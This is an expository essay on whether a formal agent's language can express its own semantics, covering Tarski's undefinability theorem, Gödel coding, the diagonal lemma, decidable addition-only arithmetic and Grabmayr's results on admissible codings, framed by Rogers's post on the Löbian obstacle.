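# Can a formal agent's language express its own meaning? What an undecidability or undefinability proof must show

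## The claim, and the terms needed to state it

A formal language is a set of expressions built from fixed symbols by exact rules. Its semantics assigns meanings to those expressions. Logicians have asked since the 1930s whether a language can describe its own semantics. The best-known answer is Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language with enough arithmetic and ordinary logic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The question also arises in agent foundations, the theory of idealised reasoning agents. Such an agent states and proves things in a formal language, and its designer may want it to work out whether it can rely on its own proofs.

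*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* (Morgan Rogers, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes up a difficulty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Suppose an agent builds a helper that reasons in the same language and acts only on what it has proved. The agent doesn't yet know which proofs the helper will find, so it would like to prove every sentence of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". Logicians call these sentences the soundness schema. Löb's theorem (1955) implies that no consistent system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove the whole schema for itself.

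Rogers replied that soundness depends on what the formulas mean, and that formulas have no meaning of their own. They get it from a semantic map, a function that takes each formula to something in the agent's environment. For example, a chess-playing agent whose rules omit castling can reason from those rules without error and still reach false conclusions about the board.

Rogers formalized the claim in a comment under the post. Let L be the agent's language and U the universe it is about, which for simplicity is a set. Let C(U) be the collection of "concepts" over U, obtained by forming sets of objects, sets of such sets, and so on up to some level. The semantic map is a function S from the formulas of L to C(U). Rogers argues that S is not a member of C(U), so no symbol of L can have S as its meaning. But "whatever L proves is true under S" is a statement about S. Rogers concludes that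 no formula of L has this statement as its interpretation, so in L it "cannot be stated, let alone proved". He takes this to hold for any S.

### Formulas, sentences and interpretations

The standard language for such questions is first-order arithmetic. Its symbols are 0, a stroke ′ for "the next number after", +, ×, =, brackets, variables, and the logical signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). The term 0′′ stands for 2. "First-order" means that the variables range over individual objects, here numbers, and not over sets of them.

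In the formula ∃y x = y + y, the quantifier ∃y binds the variable y, but no quantifier binds x, so x is called a free variable. The formula is true of 6 and false of 7, but on its own it is neither true nor false because it doesn't specify which number x is. Adding ∀x to the front leaves no free variables and gives the sentence ∀x∃y x = y + y, which is false because not every number is even. *A Short Course on Mathematical Logic* (Väänänen, 2016) illustrates the same distinction in ordinary language, with "x gets a higher salary than y" as an example of a formula and "Every non-negative number has a square root" as an example of a sentence.

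Whether that last sentence is true depends on which numbers it is about. It is true over the real numbers but false over the rational numbers, because 2 has no rational square root. An interpretation fixes a domain of objects and a reading for each symbol. A language with a fixed interpretation is an interpreted language, and each of its sentences is true or false. The intended interpretation for arithmetic is the standard model, the natural numbers with their usual operations, which the course notes *Math 557 Oct 29* write as (ℕ, +, ·, +1, 0).

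In this setting, the semantic map S takes a sentence to its truth value, and a formula with one free variable to the set of numbers that the formula is true of. For example, S takes ∃y x = y + y to {0, 2, 4, …}. Because a formula picks out the even numbers in this way, the set of even numbers is definable in the language. The claim about S is a claim about what is definable.

A theory is a set of sentences closed under proof, meaning that any sentence provable from members of the set is also in the set. One language can have many theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes two that matter here. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has seven axioms about 0, the next-number operation, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds an induction axiom for every formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then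 it holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can check whether a given sentence is one of them. The set of all sentences true in the standard model is also a theory in this language, but no machine-checkable set of axioms yields exactly that set.

A proof is a finite sequence of formulas that obeys the rules, and one can check it without knowing what any symbol means. But a formula is true or false only under an interpretation. In the usual logic, no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Classical Logic*), so a theory with true axioms proves only truths. PA does not, however, prove every truth of arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, there is a sentence that it neither proves nor refutes, and either that sentence or its negation is true in the standard model.

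A theory also does not fix its own interpretation. Even the full set of true arithmetical sentences has non-standard models, structures that make exactly the same sentences true but contain "infinitely large" numbers besides the ordinary ones. Rogers remarks that mathematicians treat the symbols of Peano arithmetic as if they were the natural numbers, although the theory has other models. This is a good reason to treat S as a separate ingredient, but it does not show whether L, once S is given, has formulas that describe S.

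### Turning formulas into numbers

To describe its own semantics, arithmetic needs a way to refer to formulas, but its formulas are about numbers. Kurt Gödel solved this problem by giving every expression a number, called its code.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through one such scheme. First, each symbol gets a number of its own: 0 gets 1, the stroke ′ gets 2, = gets 5, ¬ gets 9, and so on. The choice is arbitrary, but it has to stay fixed. An expression then becomes a sequence of numbers, and "0 = 0" becomes 1, 5, 1. To pack the sequence into a single number, take the primes in order, raise each to the corresponding number, and multiply:

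2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

So 2430 is the code of "0 = 0". Since a number has only one factorisation into primes, we can also recover an expression from its code. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′. The false sentence "0 = 0′" has the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070, and "¬0 = 0", the negation of "0 = 0", has the code 2⁹ × 3¹ × 5⁵ × 7¹ = 33,600,000.

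The language also has a name for each code. ⌜φ⌝ stands for the name of the code of φ, so ⌜0 = 0⌝ is the symbol 0 followed by 2430 strokes. Despite its length, it is an ordinary term of the language.

Facts about expressions now turn into facts about numbers. Take the property of consisting of exactly one symbol. A one-symbol expression uses only the first prime, so its code is divisible by 2 and by no other prime. Sider, in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, shows how to write this condition as a formula of arithmetic. A compact version is:

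¬x = 0′ ∧ ∀u∀v((x = u × v ∧ ¬u = 0′) → ∃w u = w + w).

Read as arithmetic, the formula is true of x when x is not 1 and every divisor of x other than 1 is even. This excludes 0, since 3 divides 0. The formula is true of 4, which codes the stroke, and false of 2430, which is divisible by 3. Under the coding, it is true of the codes of one-symbol expressions and false of the codes of longer ones.

With more work, the same method gives arithmetical formulas that hold of a number exactly when it codes a variable, a term or a well-formed formula. Negation and the substitution of a numeral for a free variable become functions on numbers. Negation, for example, takes 2430 to 33,600,000. The most useful relation is "x codes a proof, from these axioms, of the formula with code y". An algorithm can check it, and Schwarz's *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that a formula PRF(x, y)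 expresses it in the standard model. The formula ∃x PRF(x, y) then holds of y exactly when y codes a provable formula.

So arithmetic can define provability in a given axiom system. The codes of the true sentences form a definite set of numbers, which contains 2430 but not 119,070 or 33,600,000. Does a formula of arithmetic define that set?

### The T-schema

To answer, one needs a test for whether a candidate formula really defines truth. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, supplied it, summarising work he had first published in 1933. His example has become famous:

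The sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

On the right stands the sentence itself, and on the left, inside quotation marks, stands its name. Tarski is careful about this. "X is true" is only grammatical when X is a noun or works like one, and in general a remark about a thing has to contain the thing's name and not the thing. Arithmetic has no quotation marks, but it has the names of codes, which do the same job. The T-schema for L is accordingly the set of all sentences

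True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ,

one for each sentence φ of L. One member of it is True(⌜0 = 0⌝) ↔ 0 = 0. Its left side applies the formula True(x) to the numeral for 2430, while its right side is a plain equation. A formula that satisfies the whole schema is a truth predicate for L.

Tarski counted a definition of truth as materially adequate (it captures the notion we already had) if every one of these equivalences follows from it. He found the traditional alternatives, such as the formula that truth is agreement with reality, too unclear to decide whether a given definition was right. The equivalences are clear, and they keep what he valued in Aristotle's remark that to say of what is that it is, is true. Tarski called each one a partial definition because it specifies only what the truth of one particular sentence consists in. A full definition would be something like the conjunction of them all, but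 there are infinitely many, so nobody can write that conjunction down. The task is to find one formula from which they all follow.

The schema also determines the extension of "true" uniquely, as Tarski pointed out. If True₁ and True₂ both satisfy it, then for any sentence φ, True₁(⌜φ⌝) and True₂(⌜φ⌝) are each equivalent to φ, so the two formulas agree on every sentence of the language. To prove that L has no truth predicate, we therefore need only show that no formula satisfies the schema; we don't have to survey the possible theories of truth.

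Tarski also asked for what he called formal correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions*, the definition of truth should have the form "for all x, True(x) if and only if φ(x)", where the word True does not occur in φ, or be provably equivalent to a definition of that form. The definition also may not use other semantic words, such as "denote" or "mean", unless the language under study already contains them. Otherwise one could define truth in terms of meaning and leave meaning unexplained.

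Tarski stated his definitions in a metalanguage, a language for talking about another language and its semantics. To state the T-schema, the metalanguage needs a name for each sentence φ of the other language, for the left-hand side, and a copy of φ itself, for the right. Arithmetic with coding has both for its own sentences, so one can ask whether it could serve as its own metalanguage. Rogers's claim, applied to truth, is that no agent's language can serve as its own metalanguage.

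S gives values to formulas with free variables as well as to sentences, and even a definition of truth has to deal with such formulas. The sentence ∀x∃y x = y + y is built from ∃y x = y + y, which is neither true nor false, so one cannot compute the truth of the whole from the truth of its parts. Tarski solved this by first defining satisfaction, the relation between an object and a formula that is true of it. For example, six satisfies ∃y x = y + y, but seven does not. Satisfaction for a compound formula depends only on satisfaction for its components, and truth is satisfaction for formulas with no free variables.

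### The steps of a proof

With these terms defined, one could prove or refute the claim that no formula of L can state facts about S. A proof must do five things.

1. **Name the impossibility.** "Undecidable" can describe a single sentence that a theory neither proves nor refutes, or a whole theory for which no algorithm sorts the provable sentences from the rest. "Cannot be stated" is a claim about definability, which is different from both. The proof has to fix on one of these and keep to it.

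2. **Show self-reference.** Coding gives L names for its own formulas. The argument needs slightly more, namely the diagonal lemma, which provides for every formula ψ(x) a sentence θ equivalent to ψ(⌜θ⌝). Whether L has such sentences depends on what L can express, and a proof has to establish that it does.

3. **Derive the contradiction.** Assume that L has a truth predicate, apply the lemma to its negation, and compare the resulting sentence with its own instance of the T-schema.

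4. **Pass from truth to meaning.** If S takes sentences to truth values and does nothing else, this step is trivial. If S takes them to richer contents, the proof must show that a formula describing those contents would also give L a truth predicate.

5. **Rule out the languages that escape.** Take multiplication away from arithmetic and the formula x = y × z goes with it, along with the coding shown above; what is left is a theory that an algorithm can decide completely. In the other direction, the logician Jaakko Hintikka gave his "independence-friendly" logic a truth definition inside the logic itself. A theorem about agents' languages needs hypotheses that exclude such cases, and an agent whose language fails those hypotheses is outside its reach.

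## Deciding which impossibility is to be proved

According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an agent's language L cannot state that L is sound under its own semantic map S. Take the simplest case, in which S assigns truth values to sentences. "L cannot represent its own truth" could then mean any of these:

1. No algorithm decides truth. That is, no program takes the code of any sentence of L, always halts, and answers correctly whether the sentence is true.
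2. No formula of L defines truth. That is, no formula True(x) holds, under the fixed interpretation, of exactly the codes of the true sentences.
3. No consistent theory proves the T-schema. That is, any theory that contains a basic amount of arithmetic and proves the T-schema for its own language also proves a contradiction.

The three claims concern different things, namely programs, an interpreted language and theories. They are easy to confuse because all three are theorems when L is the language of arithmetic, but for other languages some can hold while others fail.

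The difference between undefinability and inconsistency matters to a designer who, instead of defining truth, adds a new symbol True to the language with the T-schema as axioms. Undefinability in the old language does not rule this out, because True is not one of the old formulas. Showing that the axioms fail in the standard model would not rule it out either, because a consistent theory needs only some model, which can be non-standard. The inconsistency result shows that the theory has no model at all. It also implies undefinability. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent, and if some formula defined truth, that set would contain every instance of the formula's T-schema, contradicting the inconsistency result.

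### Provability is undecidable but definable

Even if no program can work out which sentences are true, it does not follow that L cannot represent truth. Provability in Peano arithmetic (PA) is a counterexample to this inference.

One proof that no program decides provability in PA starts with the halting problem. Number all programs, and let K be the set of numbers n such that program n halts on input n. Suppose some program decided K. Then one could write another program that, on input n, halts if n is not in K and loops forever otherwise. Let e be this program's number. Program e halts on input e exactly if e is not in K. But by the definition of K, program e halts on input e exactly if e is in K. This is a contradiction, so no program decides K.

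Let κ(x) be an arithmetical formula that holds of n when some number codes a complete, halting run of program n on input n. If n is in K, PA proves κ(n) with a proof that verifies the run step by step. If n is not in K, κ(n) is false, and since the axioms of PA are true, PA does not prove it. So PA proves κ(n) exactly when n is in K, and a program that decided provability in PA would also decide K. Hetzl's lecture notes *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (2026) extend the result to every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic (Q).

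Yet the formula ∃x PRF(x, y) defines provability in PA. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) constructed formulas of this kind and verified their main properties with the proof checker Lean. A program that searches for a proof of an unprovable sentence runs forever, but ∃x PRF(x, y) is still false of that sentence's code y, because no number codes a proof of the sentence.

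Each instance of the soundness schema is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, ∃x PRF(x, ⌜φ⌝) → φ, so an agent that reasons in PA can state every instance, even though it cannot prove them all. The agent needs a truth predicate only to state the whole schema as one sentence, "every provable sentence is true". For such an agent, "cannot be stated" can therefore be correct only of that generalisation, not of the individual instances.

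### When undefinable implies undecidable

In arithmetic, undefinability is a stronger property than undecidability. Arithmetic can define every decidable set, so any set it cannot define is undecidable.

Hetzl proves this by following how programs build complicated functions from simple ones. The hard case is recursion, where each value depends on the one before. For example, the language of arithmetic has no symbol for powers, but a formula can express "2ⁿ = m" by asserting that there is a finite sequence that starts with 1, doubles at each step, and reaches m after n steps. For 2³ = 8 the sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8. Since a single number can code a finite sequence, "there is a sequence" becomes "there is a number". A formula can describe the run of any program in the same way, and a formula that describes the runs of a decision procedure defines the set that the procedure decides.

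Tarski's theorem therefore yields the undecidability of arithmetical truth as a by-product. The converse fails, as provability has shown.

A stronger version of the argument from programs shows that no program can even list the true sentences of arithmetic. Suppose one could. Its list would contain ¬κ(n) for every n outside K. A second program can list the members of K by running all programs side by side and noting which of them halt. We could then decide whether n is in K by waiting for ¬κ(n) to appear in the first list or n in the second, but no program decides K. A program can list the provable sentences by going through all possible proofs in order, so truth and provability differ, which already gives a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. This still does not show that truth is undefinable, because no program can list the numbers outside K either, yet the formula ¬κ(x) defines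 them. As Hetzl notes, proving undefinability requires a diagonal argument about formulas rather than programs.

### How far truth lies beyond provability

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts formulas by their unbounded quantifiers. A quantifier is bounded if it ranges only up to a given number, as in "there is a y ≤ x such that …", so a program can check it by going through finitely many cases. A Σ₁ formula puts "there is" in front of a formula whose quantifiers are all bounded, and a Π₁ formula puts "for all" in front of one. A Σ₂ formula puts "there is" in front of a Π₁ formula, a Π₂ formula puts "for all" in front of a Σ₁ formula, and so on. Every formula of arithmetic is equivalent to one at some level of the hierarchy.

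Provability in PA and the set K are both Σ₁, and the complement of K is Π₁. "Program x halts on every input" is Π₂, because it means that for every input there is a completed run.

Emil Post connected these levels with computation. The Σ₁ sets are exactly those whose members a program can list. By Post's theorem, the Σ₂ sets are those that a program could list with an oracle for K, which correctly answers whether any given number is in K. In general, the Σₙ₊₁ sets are those that a program could list with an oracle for some Σₙ set. Each level thus contains problems that would remain undecidable even if we could decide every set on the levels below.

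Arithmetical truth is on none of these levels. Hetzl shows that, for each n ≥ 1, a Σₙ formula defines truth for the Σₙ sentences, but no Πₙ formula does. If one formula defined truth for all sentences, it would be Σₙ for some such n. Restricting it to the codes of Σₙ₊₁ sentences, which a program can recognise, would give a Σₙ formula that defines truth for those sentences. But every Σₙ set is also Πₙ₊₁, and Hetzl's result rules out a Πₙ₊₁ definition of truth for Σₙ₊₁ sentences.

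Provability can be defined with one unbounded "there is", but no finite number of alternations between "there is" and "for all" is enough to define truth. No program could decide truth, even with an oracle for any one arithmetically definable set. Provability and truth are both undecidable, so an undecidability proof alone does not distinguish them.

### Arithmetic with addition only

Undefinability implies undecidability only if the language can define every decidable set. The language of Presburger arithmetic, which is arithmetic without multiplication, cannot define them all. Mojżesz Presburger studied this theory in 1929. Its language has 0, the stroke ′, +, = and the usual logical signs. It can express x ≤ y as ∃z x + z = y. It can also express that x and y leave the same remainder on division by a fixed number m, because m times z can be written as z + z + … + z.

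A program can decide every sentence of this language. The method removes quantifiers one at a time. Take the formula

∃y (x < y + y ∧ y + y < x + 3),

which requires an even number strictly between x and x + 3. Even numbers recur every two steps, so if there is one above x, there is one among x + 1 and x + 2. Both of these are below x + 3. The formula is therefore equivalent to "x + 1 is even or x + 2 is even", which no longer mentions y.

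The general step works in the same way. After some rewriting, the conditions on y are equations, lower bounds, upper bounds and conditions on remainders. If there is an equation, it fixes y, and the program can substitute its value. Otherwise, the pattern of remainders repeats with some period q, so if the conditions have a solution, they have one within q steps of a lower bound. (Among the natural numbers, 0 is always a lower bound.) The program can therefore replace "there is a y" with a finite list of cases. It rewrites ∀y as ¬∃y¬.

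For a sentence, this ends with facts about particular numbers. In ∀x∃y x = y + y, the part ∃y x = y + y becomes "x is even", so the sentence is true only if no x is odd. The program tests 0 and 1, and returns "false" because 1 is odd.

The same method shows which sets the language can define. It reduces a formula with one free variable x to a combination of remainder conditions and comparisons of x, or some multiple of x, with fixed numbers. Beyond some number N, every comparison stays true or stays false, and the remainder conditions repeat with a common period p. So for every n ≥ N, n is in the defined set exactly if n + p is, which means the set is eventually periodic. *Synchronized CTL over One-Counter Automata* (2023) gives an equivalent description, in which the set consists of a finite part and finitely many arithmetic progressions that share one period.

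Many easily decidable sets are not eventually periodic. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the primes as an example. If they were eventually periodic with period p, then for some large prime a, all of a, a + p, a + 2p, … would be prime. But this sequence includes a + ap, which equals a × (1 + p) and is not prime. So addition-only arithmetic cannot define primality, even though primality is decidable.

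A language over the natural numbers whose truths are decidable cannot define every decidable set. Let a program list the formulas with one free variable as φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, …, and consider the set of all n such that φₙ is not true of n. This set is decidable because truth is decidable. But no φₖ defines it, because k is in the set exactly when φₖ is not true of k.

### One language, two codings

Are the truths of addition-only arithmetic themselves definable in it? The answer depends on how one codes the sentences.

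First, we can use ordinary digit strings as codes. Each symbol gets its own two-digit block between 10 and 99, and we write the blocks one after another. We form the variables from a letter and a repeated mark, so that there are only finitely many symbols. If 0 gets 11 and = gets 12, then "0 = 0" has the code 111211.

Suppose the closing bracket is coded as 18. Strings that begin with two closing brackets then have codes that begin with 1818. No sentence begins this way, so no number whose first digits are 1818 codes a true sentence. These numbers come in long unbroken runs: the thousand numbers from 1,818,000 to 1,818,999, the ten thousand from 18,180,000 to 18,189,999, and so on.

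If a formula defined truth under this coding, the codes of the true sentences would form an eventually periodic set, with some period p from some number N onwards. Some run starts beyond N and is longer than p. It contains no code of a true sentence, so by periodicity no later number would be one either, and there would be only finitely many true sentences. But there are infinitely many, including 0 = 0, 0′ = 0′ and 0′′ = 0′′. So no formula defines truth under this coding, even though truth is decidable.

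This proof works without a liar sentence, because the language cannot describe the pattern of the codes. The same argument shows that the language cannot even define "x codes a sentence". Such an undefinability result arises because the language can express too little, not because of the special difficulty of defining its own truth.

The second coding gives even numbers to true sentences and odd numbers to all other strings. A program goes through all strings of symbols, from shorter to longer and alphabetically within each length, and uses the decision procedure to check whether each is a true sentence. It then assigns the string the next unused even or odd number accordingly. The shortest true sentence, "0 = 0", gets the code 0. The false sentence "0 = 0′" gets an odd number. The coding is computable in both directions, since one can run the program until the given string or number comes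 up.

Under this coding, the formula

True(x): ∃y x = y + y

defines truth. Every instance of the T-schema holds, because ⌜φ⌝ names an even number exactly when φ is true. All these instances belong to the set of true sentences of addition-only arithmetic, which is a consistent and decidable theory. So here a consistent theory proves the T-schema for its own language, and all three impossibility claims fail together.

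Anyone who objects that such a coding is a cheat must require more than computability to exclude it. Grabmayr (2018), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, rejects the same even-odd trick for full arithmetic because an acceptable coding must be computable, and anyone who could compute these codes could decide truth by checking whether a code is even. In addition-only arithmetic, truth is already decidable, so the coding is computable. A stronger requirement would exclude it, for example that the language can define the operation of substituting the name of a formula's code into the formula itself. With that operation, one could construct a liar sentence from the truth predicate that the language has under this coding, so the language cannot define the operation.

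The trick also works only for sentences. Suppose a formula Sat(x, y) defined satisfaction for formulas with one free variable. Then ¬Sat(x, x) would be such a formula, with some code d, and it would be true of d if and only if it were not true of d. Every coding leads to this contradiction. A semantic map that gives each formula the set of numbers it is true of is therefore harder to define than one that only gives sentences their truth values. A proof has to specify which map it is about.

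### What each version of the claim requires

The examples fill all four combinations:

| | Definable in the language | Not definable in the language |
|---|---|---|
| **Decidable** | Evenness, with addition only; truth of addition-only arithmetic, under the even-odd coding | Primality, with addition only; truth of addition-only arithmetic, under the digit coding |
| **Undecidable** | Provability in PA and the halting set K, in full arithmetic | Truth of full arithmetic, in full arithmetic |

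A proof that no algorithm computes the semantic map S must place S in the bottom row, in either cell. A proof that L cannot express S must place it in the right-hand column. Showing that S is uncomputable is therefore not enough to show that L cannot express it, because S could still be in either cell of the bottom row. If an agent's language contains full arithmetic and uses a computable coding, its truths belong in the bottom right-hand cell, but proving this requires Tarski's argument.

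The inconsistency claim covers every consistent theory with enough arithmetic, including theories with false axioms and theories with a new symbol for truth. It has no cell in the table, which concerns sets of codes under a fixed interpretation. A designer who plans to add a truth symbol to the agent's language needs the inconsistency claim.

Rogers claimed that no logic can express its own semantic map, whatever that map is. In the discussion under *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a commenter agreed only for logics that meet the assumptions of Tarski's theorem. The restriction is necessary, because for maps that assign truth values to sentences, addition-only arithmetic with the even-odd coding is a counterexample to Rogers's claim.

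## Showing that the language can refer to its own formulas

Tarski's argument does not apply to addition-only arithmetic with the even-odd coding, because that language can name its formulas but cannot define the substitution that a liar sentence needs. A proof about an agent's language L must therefore show two things. First, L has a name for every formula, with different codes for different formulas. Second, some formula of L defines the operation that takes the code of a formula with one free variable, replaces the variable with the formula's own name, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. Together these give the diagonal lemma: for every formula ψ(x) there is a sentence θ such that θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝) holds.

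Once the domain contains the numbers, formulas are easy to name, and most of the difficulty is in handling substitution. The name ⌜0 = 0⌝ used so far is a 0 with 2430 strokes, but Heck (2022) describes shorter numerals in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*. The construction starts with 0 and forms two new numerals from each numeral t, (0′′ × t)′ and (0′′ × t)′′, which stand for 2t + 1 and 2t + 2. Eleven rounds produce a name for 2430.

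### The diagonal lemma, line by line

Let sub(m) be the code of formula number m applied to m. To compute it, decode m into a formula A(x), replace every free x by the numeral for m, and encode the sentence A(m) that results. If m does not code a formula whose only free variable is x, let sub(m) be 0. (Inside a formula, "m" is short for the numeral of m.)

Suppose for the moment that L has a function symbol for sub, and take any formula ψ(x).

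1. Let D(x) be the formula ψ(sub(x)). Like every formula it has a code, and ⌜D⌝ is the name of that code.
2. Let θ be the sentence D(⌜D⌝), which is ψ(sub(⌜D⌝)) written out.
3. Work out the value of sub(⌜D⌝). The formula with this code is D. Putting the name of its code in for x gives D(⌜D⌝), which is θ. So the value is the code of θ.
4. The equation sub(⌜D⌝) = ⌜θ⌝ is therefore true.
5. By this equation, ψ(sub(⌜D⌝)) ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝). The left side is θ, so θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝).

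For example, let ψ(x) be ∃y x = y + y, which says that x is even. Then D(x) is ∃y sub(x) = y + y, and θ is ∃y sub(52) = y + y, where we suppose that D(x) has code 52 and θ has code 987. To find sub(52), we decode 52 to get D(x), substitute 52 for x to get θ, and encode θ to get 987. So θ is true exactly if its own code, 987, is even. Since 987 is odd, θ is false.

With the prime-power coding described earlier, the sentence constructed in the same way would be true, because every code is even. The lemma guarantees that θ and ψ(⌜θ⌝) are equivalent, but it doesn't determine whether they are true or false.

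θ contains the numeral for 52 in the term sub(52), whose value is 987, but it does not contain the numeral for 987. With prime-power codes, this indirect reference is unavoidable. A numeral for n has n strokes, and the code of an expression is much larger than the number of symbols in it, so no sentence can contain the numeral for its own code.

Arithmetic has no symbol for sub, but it can define every computable function, so it has a formula Sub(x, y) that holds exactly when sub(x) = y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* uses such a formula in place of the function symbol. D(x) becomes ∃y(Sub(x, y) ∧ ψ(y)), and θ is again D(⌜D⌝). The only number y that satisfies Sub(⌜D⌝, y) is the code of θ, so θ holds exactly when ψ(⌜θ⌝) does.

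### How much a theory has to prove

So far the equivalence is true in the standard model, which is all that a proof of undefinability needs. The claim that no consistent theory proves the T-schema needs more, because there the theory itself must prove θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝). For this it has to prove one fact about substitution:

∀y(Sub(⌜D⌝, y) ↔ y = ⌜θ⌝).

This concerns a single input, so the theory doesn't have to prove that sub has a value for every input, or anything else that requires induction. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is enough, although it cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y.

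Grabmayr works with a still weaker theory, R, due to Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson. Its axioms state the correct sums and products of particular numbers, and that different numerals stand for different numbers. For each particular n, they also include "whatever is at most n is one of 0, 1, …, n" and "every x is at most n or at least n". Q proves all of these axioms.

Let d be the code of D and e the code of θ. R has a formula F(x, y) for which it proves F(d, e) and refutes F(d, j) for every other particular number j. But some "infinitely large" number in a non-standard model might also satisfy F(d, y). R can use the last two kinds of axiom to exclude such numbers if we replace F(x, y) with Sub(x, y), which says that y satisfies F(x, y) and no smaller number does. Suppose that y satisfies Sub(d, y). If y is at most e, it is one of 0, 1, …, e, and R refutes F(d, j) for each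 of these numbers j except e. If y is at least e, it cannot be larger than e, because e satisfies F(d, y) and y is the smallest number that does. Either way, y = e.

This argument does not depend on the choice of ψ, so ψ may contain symbols for which the theory has no axioms. If a designer adds a new symbol True to the agent's language, the lemma also holds for formulas containing True, once those formulas have codes.

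### Self-reference by quotation

Defining substitution requires describing how to find and replace every free occurrence of a variable. Raymond Smullyan found a way to get self-reference just by joining strings, using what he called the norm of an expression, which is the expression followed by its own quotation. In *A Step Towards Absolute Versions of Metamathematical Results*, Grabmayr (2023) finds the same mechanism in an English sentence by the philosopher W. V. Quine, "'Yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation' yields falsehood when appended to its ..."

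Even a toy language without variables can have a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose its sentences have the forms P"X" and PN"X", where X can be any string of symbols. P"X" is true if X has some fixed property, and PN"X" is true if the norm of X has it. The norm of X is X followed by X in quotation marks. The norm of the string PN is therefore PN"PN", so the sentence PN"PN" is true exactly if PN"PN" itself has the property.

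Whether the trick works depends on the notation used for formulas. Grabmayr reports that it works in Polish notation, which puts each symbol before its arguments, but fails in the usual infix notation, where writing a name after ∃y x = y + y does not produce a sentence. Smullyan had a variant for infix notation, but it fails for notations that contain only well-formed expressions. A proof that relies on the norm may therefore cover an agent that stores its formulas as strings in Polish notation but not one that stores the same formulas as trees.

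### Codings that make truth definable

The substitution function has its own weakness, since it depends on the coding. Heck insisted in 2007, in a passage Grabmayr quotes, that Tarski's theorem must not depend on the coding. If the theorem held for only some codings, it would show little about truth.

The diagonal lemma does not hold for every coding. Grabmayr points out that the even-odd coding makes truth definable in full arithmetic too. The lemma then fails for the same reason as in arithmetic with addition only, so no formula defines sub under this coding.

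A variant numbering matters for an agent that is meant to rely on its own proofs. It assigns even numbers to the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA) and odd numbers to all other strings, so "x is even" holds of exactly the codes of provable sentences. Grabmayr shows that PA then proves its own consistency, in the form "the code of 0 = 0′ is not even". PA also proves every instance of the soundness schema, "if ⌜φ⌝ is even, then φ". If φ is a theorem, PA proves φ and hence the conditional. If φ is not a theorem, its code is odd, and PA proves that it is odd and hence the conditional. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because its proof needs the diagonal lemma.

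However, this does not help the agent. To write down the instance for a given φ, the agent must find φ's code, which requires already knowing whether φ is provable.

Requiring that a program can carry out most syntactic operations on the codes is not enough to exclude such codings. Grabmayr constructs a coding in which the codes of true sentences are multiples of 3, those of false sentences leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, and all others leave remainder 2. Given the codes of φ and χ, a program can compute the codes of ¬φ, φ ∧ χ and φ → χ, because the truth values of φ and χ determine those of the compounds. It cannot compute the code of ∀xφ(x) from that of φ(x), because φ(x) is neither true nor false, and its code leaves remainder 2 whether ∀xφ(x) is true or false.

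Once a program can compute all the operations, including this one, truth is again undefinable. We could leave conjunction out of the requirement, though. Even without ∧, the language can state that a polynomial equation has a solution in the natural numbers, and no program can decide which equations have one. So if a program can compute all the other operations under some coding, truth is still undecidable under that coding.

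The trick also works without an unusual choice of numbers. Grabmayr writes each true sentence as a string of even length and every other expression as a string of odd length. Under a standard coding of these strings, "x codes a string of even length" then defines truth. He gets the same result with strings in ordinary notation by changing the operation that generates them. The new operation alternates between true sentences and other strings rather than joining symbols, and a coding that counts the steps gives the true sentences even numbers.

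### Which codings count

Grabmayr does not regard these cases as counterexamples to Tarski's theorem. The theorem is about what a language can express with its own resources, and a coding that sorts the true sentences from the rest brings in information from outside the language. He therefore requires the language L to be able to describe the coding, by defining both the set of numbers that code strings and the operation on codes that corresponds to joining two strings. For questions about what a theory can prove, he instead requires that a program can decide the set and compute the operation.

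A coding can be definable in arithmetic even though no program can compute it. One example is the coding that gives even numbers to the theorems of PA. If we list the strings in a fixed order, this coding is definable because provability is definable. It is therefore admissible when we ask whether arithmetic can define truth (the answer is still no), but not when we ask whether PA can prove its own consistency.

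For notations, Grabmayr also requires that L can define which objects are variables, terms and formulas, and when two formulas have the same notation. L must also be able to define the operations that build a negation, a conjunction, a quantified formula and so on from their parts. Ordinary strings, trees and the nested lists used in the programming language Lisp all qualify. So does Frank Ramsey's suggestion to negate a formula by writing it upside down, although it makes every formula identical to its double negation.

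These conditions have a motivation apart from saving the theorem. They don't mention truth, and an agent could hardly reason about its formulas under a coding that violates them, since it could not describe how to build one formula from another. The logician Albert Visser had doubted that anyone could say exactly which choices are reasonable. Grabmayr doesn't need to, because he claims only that every reasonable choice meets his conditions, and unreasonable ones may meet them too. A theorem about all the choices that meet them therefore covers the reasonable ones.

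His invariance theorem shows that if L contains arithmetic with its standard interpretation, then no formula of L defines truth under any admissible notation and coding. The corresponding result for theories is that no consistent theory containing R proves the T-schema under any computable coding.

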